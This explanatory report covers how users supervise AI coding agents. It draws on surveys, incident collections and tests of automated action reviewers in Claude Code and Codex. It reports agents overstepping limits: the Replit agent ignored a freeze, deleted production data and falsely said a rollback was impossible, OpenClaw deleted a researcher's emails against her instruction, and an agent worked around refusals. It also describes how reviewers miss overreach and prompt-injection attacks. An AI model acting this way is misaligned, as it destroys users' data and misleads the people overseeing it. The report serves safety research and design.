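About 77 per cent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. About 31 per cent said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Familiarity mostly makes people less careful. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing similar requests for a while. Interviewees also said they read less when there were too many prompts, when a deadline was close,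 or when the agent worked in a controlled environment such as a sandbox. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of a faster tool.

Some of this inattention is sensible, because approving a command unread in a disposable container may do no harm, while the same approval on a laptop full of family photos could be disastrous. In the survey, 82 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 81 per cent were more willing when the request had clear bounds.

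Most respondents also named permissions they would never grant. About 62 per cent ruled out access to sensitive data and 56 per cent ruled out root access, which gives a program control over the whole machine. Only 23 per cent ruled out deletion, although 69 per cent were less likely to allow it. This may be because people can often reverse a deletion. An interviewee who was wary of deletion requests relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action.

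The researchers warn that repeated approvals may not show a preference, partly because people approve things in a hurry when they face a deadline. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. A permanent rule based on those approvals would also apply to later work done without time pressure. But some runs of approvals reflect trust, since 32 per cent said they watch less closely after an agent has performed reliably several times. The clicks look the same in both cases, so a product needs other evidence, such as the user's answer to a question asked when no work is waiting.

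Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If a user refuses to let an agent read a password file, the agent may reasonably look for a way to do the task without the password. But it may also get the password from somewhere else, which the user probably meant to forbid too. The researchers propose letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

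### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. The survey asked about both reviewing the code an agent writes and approving its actions, so the researchers could compare the two habits in the same person.

About half of the developers said they carefully review most or all agent-written code. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that carefully reviewing code does little to protect people from approving a harmful command. Developers review code after it is written and can reread it, but approving a command means predicting its effects in the middle of other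 work, and some effects, such as a leaked password, never appear in the code.

Overall, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. This figure is not directly comparable with the 21 per cent who approve by default in *Let the Agent Do It*, because it would include a developer who studies every deletion but approves every web search without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside tools. Both surveys therefore suggest that people save some of their attention for riskier requests.

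The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about the dangers makes developers more careful. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It* had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Among the 203 developers, 70 per cent of those aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those unaware of any. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action.

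The survey does not establish that warnings make people careless. Careless users may run into more incidents, and some respondents may tick more boxes in every question. The interviewee described a change in one person over time, while the survey compared different people at one moment, so both accounts can be true. But the survey counts against the hope that developers who know the stakes will automatically supervise more closely. That hope is part of the case for letting operators choose.

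Developers who gave agents more autonomy in a kind of work usually also approved more requests without close review, and autonomy had no clear link with the use of safeguards. Differences between developers accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in autonomy and differences between activities for 2 per cent, which also fits the prediction that people settle on one level. Another reading is possible, because the remaining 70 per cent includes any adjustments particular to individual developers, as well as measurement error.

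Supervision also takes effort even when the agent saves work. About 83 per cent of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. This resembles the laboratory finding that deciding when to use automation can become an extra task. Respondents who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand, but the link is weak and the survey can't show which came first.

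When the researchers asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, they asked for more reliable agents in about two thirds of the 175 usable answers, and for agents whose actions users could limit, see or undo in more than half. In *Let the Agent Do It*, 58 per cent of respondents wanted lasting records of what an agent had done. Yet only 20 per cent of the 203 developers said they log or audit agents' actions. Keeping such records may still be too much trouble, or people may care more about having them than reading them.

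### What people can report about their own attention

People can usually describe what they are trying to do, such as meet a deadline or save their effort for checking deletions. Usage logs rarely include these reasons, and the two surveys are the best evidence for them. People's reports of how closely they read prompts are less reliable, because they don't know what they missed.

Small changes in wording shift the answers. In *Let the Agent Do It*, 70 per cent of the 107 respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48 per cent said they read requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore said they pay close attention without saying they read carefully. In the same survey, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time, but 25 per cent described their attention as limited or declining when asked in those terms. The researchers think 34 per cent is probably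 too low, since people don't like to admit carelessness.

Even careful reading wouldn't guarantee a good decision. Professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 14 per cent of planted dangerous commands. They weren't the people who answered these surveys, so the 14 and 48 per cent can't be compared directly. Both could be accurate if many people read a command carefully and still don't see what it would do.

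The samples may also leave out some of the least attentive users. Both surveys discarded people who failed attention checks, and the larger one also excluded 251 responses that came in too quickly. Most of those may have been fraudulent, since the survey offered six dollars for a valid response. Such exclusions are good practice for most topics, but in a survey about attention, removing people who rush through questions loses some of the most relevant respondents. The eight practitioners who hadn't noticed permission requests are another gap, since some may have used agents that never ask and others may have switched the prompts off so long ago that they had forgotten them.

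### What 290 reports of damaged files can show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public incident reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing file access. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

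Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define categories of cause, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. One report could have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the surrounding program in 218, and user review in 105.

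Of the reports involving user review, 80 concerned automatic approval and 31 concerned prompts that didn't show what the user needed to know. At least six involved both. In one example of a poor prompt, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex displayed a line of shell code containing several commands and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which rewrites files in place. The user had to work out what the line did while also deciding whether to allow later `sed -i` edits without review.

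In one report, a Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user had a sensible reason to loosen the setting, but the change also applied to everything the agent did afterwards.

These counts can't be converted into rates of harm because nobody knows how many sessions ran without incident. Comparing the modes also requires knowing how much each was used, which the reports don't show. Suppose each report described one harmful session and 80 of the 290 had automatic approval. If a quarter of all sessions ran that way, automatic approval would be only slightly riskier than manual approval. If only a tenth did, it would be more than three times as risky.

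Public reports are also selective. Users are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a lost paragraph, and they can't post about a leaked password they never notice. The number of reports about each agent depends partly on its popularity and how its users complain, so the 97 about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub Copilot don't show which is safer. The reports include almost no successful reviews, because a user who reads a prompt and refuses it has no damage to report. Researchers can therefore use the collection to study how review fails, but not to estimate how often it works.

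The researchers' label also doesn't mean that a prompt would have prevented the harm in those 80 reports. If users had refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80. The real number could be higher, since a command that deletes a whole drive is easier to recognise as dangerous than many others.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. SaaStr published its own account, and Fortune's report (2025) largely matches it.

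1. After more than 100 hours of work over nine days, Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. By SaaStr's count, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters.
2. The agent kept making changes. When some database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands.
3. Replit used the same database for development and for live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The commands deleted 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles.
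4. Lemkin asked about recovery, and the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, as he posted on 18 July, according to LatestLY.

The freeze was only an instruction in the chat. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce it and no mode for planning without risking changes. Lemkin had chosen close supervision, but nothing outside the model enforced that choice.

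Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in a development session and called this unacceptable. The agent's explanation that it had panicked deserves little weight, because the model generated it after the event, as it did the false statement about the rollback. The Stack thought the affair was overblown, since Replit had backups and Lemkin had accepted the agent's word instead of checking. That is a fair point about the lasting damage, but the backups don't excuse the agent for ignoring the freeze.

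Replit started to give apps separate databases for development and live use, a feature that Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a beta version. Replit also promised better recovery tools and a planning-only mode, which it introduced as Plan mode on 5 September 2025. According to Replit's *Plan mode* (2025), users could plan with the agent in this mode without changing the project's code or data. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

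The separate databases are the stronger remedy because they limit what a mistaken command can reach, whichever mode the user has chosen. Plan mode protected only users who remembered to turn it on, and by November 2026 it was no longer a separate mode. Replit now advises users to ask for a plan in plain language and to say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. As documented, the restriction is again an instruction to the agent, the kind of control that failed Lemkin.

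### The researcher's deleted email

Summer Yue directs research on alignment and safety at Meta's superintelligence lab (Fortune, 2026). She had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. It handled small tasks there well enough to gain her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her much larger real inbox. Her instruction asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

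OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's emails in bulk. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the Mac mini where OpenClaw was running and ended the program there. She posted about it on 23 February 2026, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records an attempt to delete them. All these reports rest on Yue's own posts, and none mentions any change by OpenClaw's developers in response.

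Yue says the agent lost her instruction when it compacted the conversation, just as Claude Code can lose a "don't push". Instructions lost in this way contributed to 28 of the 290 file-damage reports. If she is right, the weeks on the test inbox gave her reason to trust the agent but little evidence about this danger, because a small inbox may never have made the conversation long enough to compact.

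Lemkin and Yue had both asked to be consulted, and each relied on a restriction that the system wasn't applying. This is closer to a mode error than to approval fatigue, since neither of them approved a harmful action out of habit. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission only to read her mail, she could not have lost any messages, even after the agent lost her instruction.

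## Tests of software that decides what to ask about

Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue each told an agent to check with them before acting, but both agents acted without asking. When a user chooses Claude Code's auto mode or Codex's Auto-review, software decides which actions to allow and when to involve the user.

This moves the products closer to adaptive automation, but their triggers differ from those in the laboratory. Bailey's system responded to the operator's brain activity, and one of Parasuraman's responded to lapses in monitoring. The triggers that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their reviewers concern the agent, for example a run of blocked actions, and none depends on whether the user is busy, tired or present.

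### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation. The first step that applies settles the matter.

1. If the action matches a deny rule, a rule that forces a prompt or a narrow allow rule, that rule decides.
2. If the agent only wants to read something, or to edit a file inside the project folder, the action runs without review. Protected files and the first read outside the project are exceptions.
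3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of a rule such as "Data Exfiltration" (sending data somewhere it shouldn't go), and carries on with the task.

In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the review has two checks. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Any action that passes runs at once. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Because reasoning takes time and money, the design uses it only for the few actions that the first check doesn't pass.

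The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's earlier actions, except simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for its own actions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and the results of the agent's actions made the reviewer worse at spotting overreach. The reviewer missed the least overreach when it saw only the actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Claude Code now also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and tells the reviewer whether there is any.

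A case from Anthropic's internal incident log shows what the reviewer is meant to stop. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of work in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern. Auto mode would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

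Claude Code's auto mode doesn't ask the user about most blocked actions. It returns to permission prompts only after the reviewer has blocked 3 actions in a row or 20 in total, and users can't change either number. The total accumulates over the whole session and resets only after it triggers a return to prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt, so manual control may last for only one question. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. In March, Claude Code ended such runs instead.

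### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The reviewer therefore reduced the stops by a factor of 240 in this example, and Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at roughly 200. A developer whose agents took 1,000 actions a day would get about one question every three days. This low rate is partly due to the sandbox, which let 93 per cent of the actions run without review. Auto-review therefore has less to check than Claude Code's reviewer, and a command that deletes unsaved work inside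 the project folder may never reach it.

Codex's reviewer also gets more material from the agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the updates that the agent showed the user and the results of relevant commands, and it can do its own read-only lookups. In Anthropic's test, leaving such material out worked better, but a different model or set of cases might give a different result.

Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. In a long session, even occasional mistakes by the reviewer will eventually add up to a total limit like Claude Code's 20 denials, whereas the 10-in-50 limit is reached only when recent denials have been frequent.

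### The companies' own accuracy tests

In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

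The second check makes auto mode usable because it allows about 810 of every 850 harmless actions that the first check stops. With the first check alone, auto mode would have missed less than half as much real overreach, but it would have stopped about one harmless action in twelve.

The 17 per cent figure comes from a small sample of nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If such overreach is harder for the reviewer to recognise, the true miss rate is higher. On the other hand, the reviewer now runs on a newer model.

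OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of artificial cases of overreach, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It missed 0.7 per cent of prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, and 9.8 per cent when OpenAI included categories such as destructive deletion. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, a judgement researchers often agreed with.

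OpenAI's measure of needless blocking relies on staff approvals, which don't show that an action was harmless if people approve many prompts without reading them. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved in March, and OpenAI counts this as a sign that the reviewer seldom blocks harmless actions. But some of the remaining 0.9 per cent may have been actions that the staff should have refused.

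In August, Anthropic reported further tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the cases that Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on cases that Anthropic had never seen. On these unseen cases, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The 7 per cent figure probably slightly understates the miss rate on new cases, because it includes cases that Anthropic had worked on.

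Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode. The protection made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts with Full Access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. That difference combines the effects of the sandbox and the reviewer, and OpenAI has changed Auto-review since.

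### Independent tests

Researchers outside the companies chose harder cases and found much higher rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for DevOps work (running servers and other live systems). Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what to act on, how far the effects might spread or how risky the job was. The researchers then judged each of the 253 agent actions that changed something.

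Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the dangerous actions, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which skip review. Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones (consistent with 64 of 91) and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones (consistent with 22 of 69). It therefore blocked about 30 per cent of the dangerous actions, nearly the same rate as for harmless ones, so its verdicts on these requests did not help tell the two apart.

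Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent figure, because the cases were ambiguous by design. Reasonable people might also disagree with some of the labels. The result matters most for who should decide. The person who wrote "clean up the old servers" usually knows which servers they meant, so asking the user is most likely to beat a reviewer when the request is vague. The benchmark didn't include people, so it can't show whether they would use that advantage.

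*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses another kind of missing information. A reviewer that reads only a command's text can't know what the scripts behind it will do. The paper's program, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox without network access and records its effects, such as files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. A model reviewer then reads a short report of those effects. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

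Caper was tested on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an agent could cause harm while carrying out a developer's request. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task also has a safe version, identical except that the tool is harmless.

| | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
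|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own set-up | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These are rates of harm, not miss rates, because an agent sometimes avoids the harm by itself. The second and third rows make the fairest comparison, because only the reviewing step differs. Both used an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's default, so they compare two designs more than they measure the product people use. The researchers built YoloFS-Ext around the kind of harm that Caper can detect. On SABER, which others wrote, Caper's advantage inside Claude Code is smaller but still substantial.

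A stricter reviewer didn't make up for missing information about effects. When the researchers gave their reviewer the whole conversation but no report of effects, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 17.6 per cent, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, and a tool may behave differently the next time it runs. The researchers ran each task only once. They left Codex out because its default sandbox would have kept most of these harms from reaching Auto-review.

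Caper's reports might also supply the kind of consequence statement that Hossain and colleagues tested on people. Producing the reports adds about half a second to each command Caper allows.

### Learning what a user would answer

The reviewers described so far judge whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond the request. Other systems predict what a particular user would say and ask only when unsure of the answer. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent of this kind after surveying 21 experienced users, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones.

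Hedwig first applies fixed limits, such as a folder it must never change. It then scores the proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how widely its effects could spread, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In the demonstration, actions above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary, and those below 0.20 stopped for the developer. Hedwig adjusts the weights after every decision, so it asks more often about a file after three refusals and less often about another after five approvals.

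A developer can also remove one topic, such as changes to a program's public interface, from the trusted list without erasing everything else.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented developers. Each had 20 past decisions, which Hedwig replayed three times, and the agent then did two small jobs involving 11 write operations. For the cautious developer, another model judged that 4 operations needed a question. Hedwig asked about those 4 and 2 others, while Claude Code, with the same preferences written in an instruction file, asked about only 2 of the 4. For the permissive developer, no questions were needed, but Hedwig asked 4 and Claude Code asked none. Each condition was run once, with no real users, so the results show that Hedwig responds to past decisions, but not that developers are safer or happier with it.

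Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed 205 people about which personal data an imagined assistant should share in situations such as booking a trip. Their system then predicted each person's answers from their earlier choices and those of similar people. Its predictions were 85.1 per cent accurate overall, and 94.4 per cent accurate when limited to those made with high confidence. Without any history for the person, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and history from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8 per cent.

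At 85.1 per cent accuracy, an assistant making 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong. Even its correct predictions may be poor decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that participants often granted too much or too little access, and a system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat those mistakes without asking.

### What past approvals record

A system that learns from approvals is exposed to the problem that *Let the Agent Do It* raised about permanent rules, because hurried or tired approvals would lead it to ask less. Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90 per cent or more as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code users are approval rates of 93 and 97 per cent, so typical users would meet this threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Suppose a developer reads 50 prompts carefully, refuses 10 of them and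 then approves everything unread. The overall approval rate would reach 90 per cent after 50 unread approvals. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight, to follow changing preferences. If only the last 50 decisions counted, the same developer would reach 90 per cent after 25 unread approvals, because the earliest careful decisions would no longer count.

Data on code review are consistent with this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that when people reviewed pull requests written by agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their experience. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. The code changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period.

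Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, so that later pull requests deserved approval more often. The study's checks can't rule this out, because the size of a change is a poor measure of its quality. A system that learns only from approvals faces the same difficulty. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help to separate the two explanations, but its evaluation doesn't test that.

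Model reviewers avoid most of this problem because they check actions against fixed rules and the user's request. A user who approves a hundred commands by reflex doesn't loosen auto mode's rules. But the company sets those rules, and they may not suit the user.

### What the user still controls and notices

In Anthropic's auto mode, users' deny rules and forced prompts still apply, and users or their administrators can name the code repositories, cloud storage and domains that the reviewer should trust. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, and users can write their own version, though an organisation's policy takes precedence.

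Users have less power to overrule a particular decision. In Codex, a user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer considers that approval and may still refuse. Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", including sending code or secrets to an outside destination, that its reviewer should never approve, even if the user has. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

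Users mostly notice the notifications of blocked actions. At Gusto, a payroll-software company, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, so in the rest no such notification reminded the user that a reviewer was making decisions.

Changes to the rules are harder to notice. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to a project's main branch as an action that auto mode blocked by default. By November, the default rules allowed such pushes if the content passed the other rules. A user who learned in spring that auto mode would block these pushes, and changed no settings, had less protection by autumn. In the other direction, the list of things blocked by default grew from more than 20 rules to more than 40 entries. Each change may be sensible, but the status bar showed the same label throughout.

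### Whether a rare prompt finds an attentive person

A prompt that appears after repeated blocks deserves more attention than an ordinary one, because blocked actions are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose the reviewer judges 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and makes errors at the rates Anthropic published in March. It would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. About one in six blocked actions would then be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all actions.

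Five out of six would still be false alarms, though, and a user who sees several in a row may conclude that the reviewer is usually wrong. Anthropic's documentation encourages that conclusion by explaining that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. A user who expects false alarms will tend to approve the action, even when the agent really is trying to do something harmful.

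Prompting users less often probably helps only a little by itself. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, and a reviewer that goes days without prompting the user can at best restore that early level. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the group with standing rules saw fewer prompts for overreach than the group that decided every action, yet approved a larger share of them. However, no reviewer had objected to those actions before the users were asked.

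A user called back after hours away also knows less about the work than one answering ordinary prompts, who has at least seen the previous steps. After 200 unwatched actions, the user has to work out what the agent has been doing before the question makes sense, and will be tempted to trust the agent because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

The older experiments suggest giving the user back more than one decision. Parasuraman's participants monitored better after ten minutes of manual work, but a single approval gives the user little chance to rebuild an understanding of the work. Keeping the session in Manual for the next twenty actions would be closer to what the experiment tested, though it would bring back some of the interruptions that led people to leave Manual.

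Neither company reports how often users approve the prompts that follow repeated blocks, or how many of the approved actions proved harmful. Both have the records to find out. Anthropic has already graded flagged sessions for harm and could grade these prompts the same way.
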